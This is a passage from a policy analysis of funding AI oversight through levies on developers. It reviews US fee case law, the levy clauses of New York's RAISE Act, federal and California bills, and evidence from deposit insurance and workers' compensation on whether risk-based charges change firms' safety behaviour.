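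Later decisions made the test easier to meet. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit required the FCC to identify the service behind each fee, show what it cost and exclude the cost of work that served an independent public interest. In *Mississippi Power & Light v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), another appeals court let the NRC recover the full cost of reviewing licence applications, although the public also benefited from the reviews. An agency therefore has to show that it gave the payer a particular service, but it does not have to split the cost just because the service also helps others.

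CAISI's tests are voluntary, so the 1952 Act would probably allow it to bill a developer that requested a test. It could not rely on the Act to bill the industry for developing test methods or keeping investigators on standby. A compulsory test would be easier to charge for if the developer had to pass it before releasing its model. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release the model after the deadline, so it might argue that the test had given it no benefit.

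### When Congress authorises a levy

Congress can authorise fees that the 1952 Act does not. In the 1980s it responded to the NRC's problem by letting the agency charge licence-holders annual fees, which courts upheld. The Supreme Court addressed the general question in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a case about a law requiring pipeline companies to pay for federal pipeline safety programmes.

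A pipeline company argued that the charge was really a tax, and that Congress had to give more detailed instructions when delegating its power to tax. The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that, whether or not the charge was a tax, Congress needed only to give the agency an "intelligible principle", the same loose standard that applies to other powers it delegates. Under the 1974 decisions, Congress must state clearly that it intends regulated companies to pay for work that does not directly benefit them.

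The pipeline law met the standard easily. It identified the payers, limited the money to pipeline safety and required the Department of Transportation to allocate the fees according to volume carried times distance, miles of pipe, revenue, or some combination of these. Total fees could not exceed 105 per cent of what Congress had appropriated for the programmes. The Court did not ask whether each company had caused its share of the cost. The allocation measures loosely tie the fees to cost causation, but the Constitution did not require Congress to use them.

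*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a looser law. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural health care. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, and by 2025 the rate exceeded a third of the companies' interstate and international revenue. The law sets no maximum rate or amount. It requires the funding to be "sufficient" for the programmes, and the challengers said this let the FCC raise as much as it liked.

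The Court held, six to three, that "sufficient" sets an upper limit as well as a lower one, because an agency that collects more than its programmes need has collected more than is sufficient. Justice Kagan's majority opinion also relied on the law's description of who should benefit and which services the fund should support. She rejected the demand for a numerical cap, partly because a meaninglessly high number would satisfy it. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, regarded the payments as taxes and thought Congress had to decide for itself how much to take.

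The telephone companies that paid in that case did not cause the costs. They do not make rural schools poor or remote, although they may benefit from a network that reaches more people. Congress could therefore probably charge AI developers for work that has little to do with them, such as training evaluators for hospitals, if it said so clearly. The ruling protects developers from an overseer that collects more than the law allows it to spend, but not from a legislature that includes too many costs in the levy.

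Payers can still challenge how an agency divides its fees among them when the law sets a standard for doing so. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1993), a uranium processor said foreign competition prevented it from passing its annual fee on to customers. The NRC had accepted a similar argument from universities and exempted them. The court told the agency to explain why it had treated the company differently, but left the fee in place in the meantime. An AI regulator that gave some developers a discount would need a reason that did not apply equally to the others.

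The federal Constitution requires something close to cost causation in one area. When a government charges a landowner for a building permit, the charge may have to be roughly proportional to the effects of the building. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a California man who had to pay $23,420 towards roads before he could put up a prefabricated house. The Supreme Court held that the county could not avoid this test just because its legislature had set the fee. The rule protects people's rights in their land, so an AI developer would have difficulty extending it to a levy on AI.

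### California's test

Since 1978, California's constitution has required a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to raise state taxes, but not to impose fees. In 1991 the legislature passed, with a smaller majority, a charge on companies whose products had contributed to lead in the environment. The money was to pay for screening and follow-up care for children at risk of lead poisoning. Sinclair Paint paid the charge and then sued for a refund, arguing that it was an illegal tax.

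The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Sinclair Paint v. State Board of Equalization* (1997). It held that the state could make companies pay to reduce harm their products had helped cause, as it could charge a factory for controlling pollution, and that the charge might also encourage safer products. The company could still try to prove at trial that the fees exceeded the programme's cost, or that its own share had no fair relationship to its responsibility. The court endorsed a fairly broad form of cost causation, because the children needed care as a consequence of the industry's products, and that care was not a service to the industry.

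California voters narrowed the state's power to charge fees in 2010 with Proposition 26. Any compulsory state charge is now a tax unless it fits one of a few exceptions, and none of them covers charges that pay for reducing harm. The exception most useful for AI oversight covers the reasonable cost of issuing licences and permits, carrying out investigations, inspections and audits, and enforcing the results. The state must prove that the charge raises no more than necessary and that each payer's share has a "fair or reasonable relationship" to the payer's burdens on, or benefits from, the government's activity.

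The state can justify a division of the bill by the burdens developers create (cost causation) or the benefits they receive (beneficiary pays), which helps it defend a levy based on AI revenue. In the three-developer example, B pays more than A under that formula and would object that its share ignores the burden it creates. The state could answer that a developer with more sales benefits more from public confidence in AI. That answer is plausible but would need evidence, and it would be much weaker if the state counted the revenue of B's whole corporate group.

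The state does not have to match each payer's bill to the exact burden that payer creates. In *California Farm Bureau Federation v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2011), a case about fees on holders of water permits and licences, the California Supreme Court said that courts should measure proportionality across the payers as a group. The court was more concerned that the board also did some work related to people with older water rights, who paid nothing, and it sent the case back for findings on who was paying for that work. A California AI levy would raise the same issue if the overseer spent time on developers below the threshold.

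### Writing a levy law

The table applies these tests to the main kinds of oversight spending. The entries are inferences from the decisions, because no court has ruled on an AI levy.

| Spending | Federal fee under the 1952 Act | Federal levy under a clear new law | California charge without a two-thirds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a developer must pass before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test with no effect on release | Doubtful if compulsory | Yes | Yes, as an inspection |
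| Shared test methods | Only as part of the cost of a test | Yes | Probably, if inspectors use them |
| Standby investigators | No | Yes | Probably, if they investigate the payers |
| Study of foreign models | No | Yes, if the law includes it | Probably not |

A federal law should therefore define which developers it covers and state that they must pay for oversight whether or not they benefit from it directly. It should list the activities that the fees fund and those that taxpayers fund, such as the study of foreign models and the oversight of exempt companies. The word "sufficient" limits spending only if the law also specifies what the money must be sufficient for. With a ceiling like the one for pipelines, an overseer with a $57 million budget could collect at most $59.85 million.

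The law should also fix the order of charging. In the three-developer example, the overseer would bill the $21 million of direct costs first and use the levy for the remaining $36 million. The law needs to name the levy's allocator and define it closely enough for a company to calculate its own share. If the allocator is revenue, the law should specify whether to count worldwide or domestic sales, and whether to count AI products or the whole corporate group. Ofcom is in court over the choice between worldwide and domestic sales, and the EU lost its Digital Services Act case because it had put its counting method in the wrong kind of legal document.

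Federal courts would not require the legislature to add a cost-causation standard. Adding one would give payers another ground for suing, but it would also let them challenge a cross-subsidy that would otherwise be lawful. The California wording is a reasonable compromise if the law applies it to groups of payers and drops the reference to benefits, because that reference could justify almost any division of costs by revenue. The overseer would need to keep accounts for each activity from the start, because it could not easily reconstruct them during a lawsuit.

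Finally, the law should cover billing mistakes, for example by requiring the overseer to credit each developer with its own overpayment, even if it has since left the scheme, and to pay interest if a court orders a refund. The law should also require developers to keep paying while they sue, since a developer disputing an invoice might itself be under investigation.

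## Levies in AI laws and bills

New York will start charging AI developers for oversight on 1 January 2027. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* specifies who must pay and which costs they must cover, but not how to divide those costs among them. The sponsors of a federal bill proposed broad powers to charge fees in June 2026 and dropped most of them in July. Californian lawmakers and campaigners have proposed levies since 2024, but none has become law.

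### New York's pro rata shares

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's levy applies to large frontier developers, with the same thresholds as California's SB 53 (10^26 operations and $500 million of annual revenue, counting the whole corporate group). Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, these companies must each file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) and pay their share of the costs.

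DFS charges these developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act's obligations, "including all direct and indirect costs". The office must run a reporting channel, review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and receive summaries of risks from models that companies use internally. It can also write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report. It has no duty to test models, so the office should cost much less than a testing institute like Britain's.

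Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the assessment more narrowly, as covering DFS's cost of administering the disclosure obligations. The clause appears in the section on disclosure statements, but it refers to the obligations that "this article" imposes. The article is the whole Act, so the wider reading is more natural.

The cost pool fits cost causation fairly well. It leaves out work that developers did not cause, such as the study of foreign models. The main exception is that frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report critical incidents but pay nothing, so the large developers cover the cost of reviewing those reports.

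How the costs will be divided is much less clear, because the New York State Legislature left "pro rata" undefined. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes DFS's rulemaking authority as broad, and the department could use it to choose a basis for dividing the costs. DFS does not appear to have published such a rule, with less than a month to go.

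Group revenue would be the easiest allocator for DFS to adopt, because DFS needs that figure anyway to check which companies are above the threshold, but it also shifted the most money onto developer B in the three-developer example. Equal shares would suit this office better, because every large developer files the same kind of statement and summaries whatever its size, and there is no laboratory to pay for. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would owe $1 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

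The Act has no cap on the levy, no rule for returning a surplus, and no billing date. A developer cannot pay a share that DFS has not calculated, so the ban on operating without paying presumably cannot apply until the first bills go out.

A company that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. If a company pays late, the office can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that a developer owing $1 million pays only that debt, or that it pays $2 million, since the penalty comes on top of any other liability under the Act. For most developers, losing the right to operate in New York would matter more than either penalty.

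### From wide federal fees to narrow ones

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked together on two federal proposals in the summer of 2026. The first, a House discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation. It would also have let CAISI's director charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers and to the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that CAISI would license. A *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Trahan's office calls this "additional fee authority", which suggests that the sponsors wanted the fees on top of the public money.

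The fees could have recovered the cost of nearly everything CAISI did. Its duties in the draft include evaluating foreign competitors' AI systems, developing ways to detect AI-generated content, examining the chip supply chain and listing high-priority occupations for training. Developers do not cause most of this work. If CAISI spent $100 million a year, for example, and $45 million of that went to overseeing domestic developers and licensing IVOs, cost causation would limit the fees to $45 million, but the draft would have allowed up to $100 million.

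The draft said that fees must not exceed CAISI's costs, which would have prevented a profit without limiting the total. The director could have spent the fees without a further vote in Congress, so nobody outside CAISI would have had to approve an increase. The draft also didn't require CAISI to subtract public money before calculating the fees. If Congress had paid the whole $100 million, CAISI would still have incurred those costs and might have tried to recover them again from developers. A court would probably have rejected that reading, but one more sentence in the draft would have ruled it out.

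The draft would have required the director to set the fees by rule after public comment, so it left CAISI to decide how to divide the costs. Charging IVOs for their own licences would have fitted cost causation well, although IVOs would probably have passed the fee on to the developers that hired them.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a different bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has not become law. It would give the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The sponsors reduced the fee power to one sentence, under which the Under Secretary would charge large frontier developers enough "to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only registration, which means receiving each developer's annual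 disclosure statement and publishing a list of those that have filed.

The costs to be recovered are small, and the developers who pay them closely match those who cause them. Each registration creates about the same amount of work, so equal fees would be reasonable even though the bill does not require them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must collect a "sufficient" amount, a word the Supreme Court has read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. If running the registry cost $500,000 a year and ten developers registered, each would owe $50,000 under equal fees. A developer that failed to pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, which would equal the fee after five days.

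The fee does not cover reviewing incident reports, writing safety rules, licensing IVOs or issuing emergency orders against dangerous models. Taxpayers would have to pay for that work, but the bill does not authorise any money for it. The Under Secretary could not easily use the 1952 fee law to recover the cost, because reviewing an incident report is not a service to the company that sent it.

The FRONTIER Act would still make developers pay for some oversight directly. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess their safety practices continuously. Each developer would pay the direct costs of work on its own models, as cost causation requires, without a levy. Developers would not pay the joint and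 standby costs.

The federal bill also uses a different test from New York's for who pays. A company counts as a large frontier developer if its group had more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue that spent $3 billion on development would pay the federal fee but not New York's levy. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that trained one frontier model cheaply might owe only New York's levy. The federal test fits cost causation better because development spending is more closely tied than revenue to the decision that makes oversight necessary.

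### Two registers for the same companies

The federal registration section closely resembles New York's. Both require a developer to provide its business names, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. If both took effect as written, developers would pay two offices to hold almost the same information. Neither fee would involve a cross-subsidy, but the second register would provide little new information.

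The FRONTIER Act may prevent this. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about transparency, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. It lists New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the provision targets. It is unclear whether an obligation already in force would count as new. New York could also argue that a duty to pay is separate from the duties in the federal bill.

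That argument would not save much of the levy. DFS can recover only the cost of administering the obligations in the RAISE Act, so if federal law removed those obligations, it would have almost nothing to recover. A levy that paid for oversight in general would be less vulnerable to this, but harder to defend under cost causation.

### California's proposals

California's legislature considered fees two years before New York adopted its levy. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and certify each year that they had complied. The bill's 3 July 2024 version would have allowed a new Frontier Model Division to charge fees, including one for submitting a certificate. The fees had to cover the division's reasonable running costs and could not exceed them. Governor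 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The certificate fee matched cost causation well, since each developer would have paid when it gave the division a certificate to process. The other fees could have covered less closely related work, such as drafting model jury instructions and advising the governor on emergencies. The division also had to convene a committee to write guidelines for open-source models that were not capable of causing critical harm, and developers of dangerous models would have paid for that work.

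SB 1047 controlled the total better than the federal draft did, because the division could spend its fees only after the legislature appropriated them. That would have let lawmakers refuse an increase. The bill's official digest listed it as needing only a majority vote. California requires a two-thirds vote for a tax, so the legislature was evidently treating the charges as fees.

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a California resident, filed a ballot initiative that would have set up a much larger regulator. As amended, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would have created a California AI Safety Commission, which would have certified companies' plans for limiting harm and could have delayed increases in their models' capabilities. In *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the state's Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of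 millions of dollars a year, generally covered by charges and penalties on the companies.

The initiative came closest to a complete formula. Each company would have paid an annual assessment of up to 0.5 per cent of its Californian revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million. A company with no revenue yet would have paid according to its research spending in the state. Basing the assessment on Californian revenue avoids the complaint Meta has made about Ofcom's fees.

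Suppose the three developers in the earlier example earn a tenth of their AI revenue in California, so that A earns $4 billion there, B $5 billion and C $1 billion. At the full rate, A would owe $20 million, B would owe $25 million but have its bill capped at $20 million, and C would owe $5 million, for a total of $45 million. If the commission cost $57 million a year, it would be $12 million short, and the initiative did not allow taxpayers to cover the gap beyond a start-up loan of up to $10 million. If the commission cost only $30 million, a rate of 0.3 per cent would be enough, but the funding provisions did not require it to lower its rate, so it could have collected $15 million more than it needed.

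For some companies, the registration fee would also have exceeded the first annual assessment. A company with Californian revenue just above $100 million would have paid $1 million to register, and the commission would have credited this against its first assessment. Even at the highest possible rate, that assessment would have been about $0.5 million, and the initiative had no provision for refunding the difference.

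Oldham justified the measure on the principle that those who cause harm should bear its cost, and compared it to environmental law. The argument is stronger for compensating workers who lose their jobs than for funding a regulator, because the size of the harm does not determine the cost of oversight. The assessments would have funded only the commission, and each company would have had to address the harms through its own plan.

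The initiative's treatment of open-weight models does fit cost causation. A company would have had to assess the risks before releasing a model's weights, but the model would no longer have counted as a covered system after an unrestricted release. The company would therefore have paid while it still controlled the model.

Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that the state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 5 February 2026 and that it was withdrawn three weeks later. It needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot. A related initiative, which also failed to reach the ballot, would have charged 1 to 2 per cent of Californian gross revenue, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The 1 per cent minimum is hard to reconcile with cost recovery, because it would have raised at least $100 million a year from A, B and C, whatever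 the regulator cost.

### The clauses compared

| Measure | Costs covered | Payers | Allocator | Limit on the charge | Penalty for not paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | Administering the whole Act | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500m a year | "Pro rata", undefined | Cost of administration | An amount equal to the debt, and a ban on operating |
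| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Registration only | Frontier developers with at least $1bn of AI spending and over $50m of revenue in three years | Undefined | Cost of registration | $10,000 a day, and a ban on operating |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Almost all of CAISI's work | Frontier developers with group revenue above $500m a year, and IVOs | Left to a rule | CAISI's costs | None in the fee clause |
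| SB 1047 (July 2024 version, vetoed) | Running the Frontier Model Division | Mainly developers submitting certificates | A fee per certificate, the rest undefined | Reasonable costs, with spending subject to appropriation | None in the fee clause |
| Initiative 25-0034 (withdrawn) | Running the commission | Companies with large AI research operations in California | Revenue from California | 0.5 per cent of that revenue and $20m per company | Up to $50m under a general penalty clause |

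The FRONTIER Act follows cost causation most closely in its choice of costs, but it charges for very little. The June draft is the weakest on the choice of costs. New York's pool is a better model for a levy that has to fund an overseer, provided DFS chooses an allocator that reflects DFS's workload. The initiative had the clearest allocator, but the amount raised was the least connected to the amount spent.

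None of the five requires the overseer to bill direct costs first and divide only the rest, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. This matters little for New York, whose office does no testing, but it would matter a great deal for CAISI, which tests models.

### A tax for a different purpose

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders has published, would take far more from AI companies than any of these levies. Companies would pay an excise tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury owned half of each company. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics, so it would cover chip makers as well as developers.

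The shares would go into a public fund. Each year, Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and education. If a company worth $100 billion paid the tax, the Treasury would hold shares worth $50 billion, and Congress could spend about $2.5 billion a year. That is more than 40 times the overseer's $57 million budget in the three-developer example.

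The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource that companies built from other people's books, art, code and conversations, and compare the fund to the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. This argument is based on who owns the value of AI rather than on the cost of oversight, so a company whose models needed no testing would still owe half its shares.

The fund would give the government some influence over safety, because its commissioners would vote the shares and choose company directors to promote several goals, including public safety. A director could press a company to delay a risky release, but the government would still need evaluators to find out whether the release was risky, and the bill does not fund them.

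### The debate about paying

Public debate over these laws has mostly been about other provisions. Wiley's summary of the RAISE Act covers the disclosure statement and the $1,000 daily penalty but does not mention the assessment. Trahan's office leaves the registration fee out of its summary of the FRONTIER Act. These omissions are understandable while the sums are small, but as a result, those who pay New York's assessment may not examine the term "pro rata" until they are billed.

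Advocates of stronger oversight have also left partly open who should pay for it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have federal examiners test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices. It proposes "dedicated funding" for the examiners but doesn't identify the source. Developers would pay for any private examinations through a fund run by the regulator. Under this plan, developers would be charged more only if private examiners took over some of the work, even though developers cause the cost of government examinations just as much.

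The Sanders bill cites proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic for public funds that would share the wealth from AI. Those proposals concern the distribution of profits, so a developer could support them and still oppose a levy for oversight. A company might also object to giving up its shares but readily accept an annual bill of $1 million, particularly if its competitors had to pay the same.

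## Effects on developers' spending on safety

None of the levy clauses written in New York, Washington or California would require the overseer to charge a careful developer less than a careless one. If the developers split the levy equally, each of the three in the earlier example owes $19 million of the $57 million pool whatever it does. If A spends another $5 million to protect its models from theft, its levy stays the same. Under a levy based on AI revenue, if B lost $1 billion of sales because it held back a risky model, its bill would fall by only about $0.3 million.

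A's precautions could still lower its bill by making the overseer's work cheaper, but the other developers would get most of the saving. If better safeguards at A saved the overseer $1 million of joint work, A's equal share would fall by only a third of that. Billing direct costs separately works better, because a developer that avoids a $1 million retest keeps the whole saving. But it only makes developers consider the cost of overseeing them, which can be very different from the danger they create, since a model may be quick to test and still be dangerous.

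A levy of this size is also unlikely to reduce spending on safety, at least at the largest companies. Anthropic, for example, has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public.

### Charging for harm instead of oversight

Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Suppose that each year developer A's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and that A would never have to pay for any of it. The expected harm, and therefore the tax, is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and lowers the chance by a tenth would cut the tax by $5 million, so A would adopt it. Without the tax, A would have no financial reason to adopt the safeguard, because the benefit would go entirely to other people.

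If A, B and C each had such a model, the tax would raise $150 million a year, nearly three times what the overseer spends. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that AI taxes can correct harmful activity, redistribute uneven gains and costs, and fund regulatory capacity. A charge designed only to fund the regulator may do very little to correct harm.

A Pigouvian tax on dangerous AI is hard to set because nobody knows the size of the expected harm. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the right tax would be $5 million instead of $50 million, and no test can yet tell these two risks apart. Existing proposals therefore tend to tax things that are easier to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which is about efficiency rather than safety, lists taxes on data centres' electricity, on carbon emissions and on the number of computing operations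 each company uses. It also describes a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell, an idea from Korinek and Lockwood (2025). A tax on operations would make large training runs more expensive, but two developers that used the same number of operations would pay the same tax even if one had much better safeguards.

### What a lower risk score is worth

An overseer can add an incentive to a cost-recovery levy by dividing the pool according to risk scores:

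bill = C × r ÷ R

Here C is the pool, r is the developer's own score and R is the sum of all the scores. Doubling every score leaves every bill unchanged, so the overseer has to judge only how risky the developers are compared with one another. This requires much less information than a Pigouvian tax would.

Suppose the three developers each score 1, so R is 3 and each pays $19 million. If A cuts its score, r, by 10 per cent to 0.9, R falls to 2.9. A's bill becomes $57 million × 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or $17.7 million, a saving of about $1.3 million. B and C each pay about $0.65 million more, because the overseer must still recover the full $57 million. A saves less than 10 per cent of its bill because cutting its score also lowers R, the total by which the overseer divides.

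The saving depends on how much of the total score belongs to the developer.

| Share of total score | Bill ($m) | Saving from cutting own score by 10% ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 0.52 |
| 33% | 19.0 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 45.6 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 57.0 | 0 |

A developer with 80 per cent of the risk would gain less from the same proportional improvement than one with a third, although its improvement would do the public far more good. If the three equal developers all cut their scores by 10 per cent, none would save anything under the levy, but each would save $5 million under the Pigouvian tax.

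Applying the score only to joint and standby costs fits cost causation better but weakens the incentive further. With $21 million of direct costs billed separately, the score would apply to only $36 million, and A's saving would fall to about $0.8 million.

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so these amounts are easier to compare with the revenue lost by delaying a release. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Sales of existing models continue during a delay, so suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, or $9.1 million a day. A developer of that size would bring in as much as the $1.3 million saving by releasing the model about three and a half hours earlier. Its entire $19 million bill equals about two days of the extra revenue. The loss from waiting would be smaller than the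 lost revenue, since serving customers costs money, but the levy would still be a small consideration in deciding when to release.

### Banks that paid for their risk

Deposit insurance provides some of the best evidence on whether risk-based charges change behaviour. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits in American banks and has charged riskier banks higher premiums since 1993. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, studied an accident of timing that made similar banks pay very different amounts.

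In the mid-1990s the FDIC ran separate funds for commercial banks and savings institutions. Members of both paid premiums of 23 to 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits, depending on their risk. The law required the FDIC to cut premiums once a fund had enough money. The banks' fund reached that point in May 1995, and by 1996 its safest members paid nothing, while its riskiest still paid 27 cents. Savings institutions stayed on the old rates until the end of 1996. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, being in the riskiest category instead of the safest cost an extra $2.7 million a year under the new rates, compared with $0.8 million under the old ones.

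The steeper schedule seems to have worked. Risky members of the banks' fund were more likely to move to a better category than comparable savings institutions were, and safe members were less likely to move to a worse one. Shoukry found little difference between the two groups in most of the periods when they faced the same rates. However, the study measured safety by the categories that set the premium, which depend on a bank's capital and its examiners' ratings, so banks may have improved on those measures more than in other respects.

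Institutions that paid more also looked for ways around the charge. They cut deposits as a share of their liabilities by about 1.2 percentage points and borrowed instead from Federal Home Loan Banks, because that borrowing carried no premium. They held less cash and lent more, which made them riskier in ways the premium did not reflect. Some exploited a loophole in the rules for selling deposits. When Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial in 1995, its deposits in the expensive fund fell by about $7 billion, but Greenpoint's deposits in that fund rose by only about $3 billion.

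Even after these manoeuvres, the higher premiums cut the savings institutions' return on assets by about a fifth compared with the banks, and small and medium-sized institutions bore most of the loss. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, estimated that the gap in premiums equalled about 18 per cent of savings institutions' 1994 pre-tax income. By comparison, a $19 million levy would be about 0.3 per cent of a year's profit for a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and its adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent.

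According to Shoukry, such a charge works only if the higher premium costs a risky firm more profit than becoming safer would. Banks met this condition easily, because the study found no sign that riskier banks earned more on average. A developer that skips a month of testing may gain customers from its rivals, so the charge would have to be much larger.

Deposit insurers have been slow to adopt risk-based premiums. Fewer than half the members of their international association used them at the end of 2018, according to Shoukry. India replaced its flat rate only on 1 April 2026, the Centre for Financial Accountability reports. Bank supervisors have capital ratios and decades of examination records, while an AI overseer would have to invent most of its risk score.

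### Employers that paid for their injuries

Workers' compensation pays employees who are hurt or become ill at work. Many countries base employers' premiums partly on their past claims, a practice called experience rating. It resembles a levy based on the number of incidents, and it raises the question of whether employers prevent injuries or only claims.

Lengagne and Afrite (2015), in *Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences*, studied a change of practice in the French region of North-Picardy. The regional insurance office had been charging few of the work-related muscle and joint disorders it recognised to the employers responsible (441 of 1,536 cases in 2004). After the national office intervened in 2007, the number of cases charged per workplace nearly quadrupled. Employers found out in the second half of 2008.

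Between 2008 and 2009, charged cases fell by 15 per cent compared with those at similar workplaces outside the region. Days of absence fell by 14 per cent, and wage payments to absent workers by 19 per cent. Very small and new firms, whose premiums did not depend on their own claims, had no such fall. This suggests that the charge caused the change. The effect came from industries where these disorders are common. In the following year, only the fall in wage payments remained statistically significant.

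Lengagne and Afrite could not tell whether workplaces had become safer. Employers might have adapted jobs so that people could return to work sooner, but they might also have disputed claims, discouraged reporting or avoided hiring workers who were likely to fall ill. The bills may also have worked partly by informing employers, since each came with a list of the employer's cases and their costs. An overseer of AI developers could easily provide something similar by itemising its invoices.

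American evidence is similar. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by California's insurance rating bureau, compared employers that had just become subject to experience rating with others of similar size and industry. The newly rated employers' claims fell by 17 per cent more in the first year. Employers whose rating went from better to worse than average also reduced their claims more than others did, and the gap reached 8 per cent by the third year. The bureau counted claims, however, so part of these reductions could come from workers reporting fewer of their injuries. Neuhauser (2012) estimated that extending experience rating to more small employers would reduce injuries by 8 to 16 per cent, and called this "a safety effect, not a reporting effect".

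Bruce and Atkins (1993) found that after Ontario introduced experience rating, fatality rates fell by 40 per cent in forestry and 20 per cent in construction. This is fairly good evidence of a real effect on safety, because deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries. But Philipsen and Faure, who describe the study in *The Role of Private Insurance in Governing Work-Related Risks*, consider the literature as a whole mixed. Several studies found no effect, particularly among small firms, which may not understand how their premiums work. Another found that Ontario employers outsourced dangerous jobs to temporary work agencies, which moved the risk without reducing it. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007 and found lower claim rates after the province strengthened the scheme in 2004. The pattern across types of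 claim suggested that firms might be managing claims as well as preventing injuries.

Researchers also surveyed 699 workers in British Columbia with work-related injuries or illnesses to estimate how often employers suppress claims (Institute for Work & Health, 2021). Depending on the question, between 3.7 and 13.0 per cent described pressure from their employer not to claim or not to report lost time, and the institute thought the lower end more likely. Bonuses for accident-free workplaces were more common among employers that workers described as suppressing claims (41 per cent) than among the others (6 per cent).

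The survey did not test experience rating, and it deliberately included more of the workers likely to face pressure. But an accident-free bonus gives people a reason not to report accidents, as a charge per incident does. Under-reporting was also widespread for more ordinary reasons. Just over half of those who lost two or more days of work made no claim, most often because they did not know they could or thought it was not worth the time. British Columbia later strengthened its law against claim suppression, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *What research can do* (2023).

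### Charges that discourage caution

An AI overseer would depend on developers' reports even more than a compensation board does, because a model cannot file a claim as an injured worker can. If the overseer bills a developer for each incident, as described earlier, the developer may save money by hiding incidents that only its own staff know about. Suppose an inquiry costs $562,000, the rough figure for METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and the overseer would discover one in ten hidden incidents. A developer caught hiding an incident would pay for the inquiry plus a penalty. Hiding would then be cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeded about $5.1 million, or about $10.7 million if the overseer would discover only one in twenty.

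The inquiry fee is probably a small part of what deters reporting, since lawsuits and bad publicity can cost much more. But an overseer can easily avoid adding to the problem by charging for serious incidents regardless of who discovers them and reducing the charge when the developer reported first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related safe harbour, in which companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive lower penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives, and that reporting could be mandatory for developers and voluntary for the companies that use their models.

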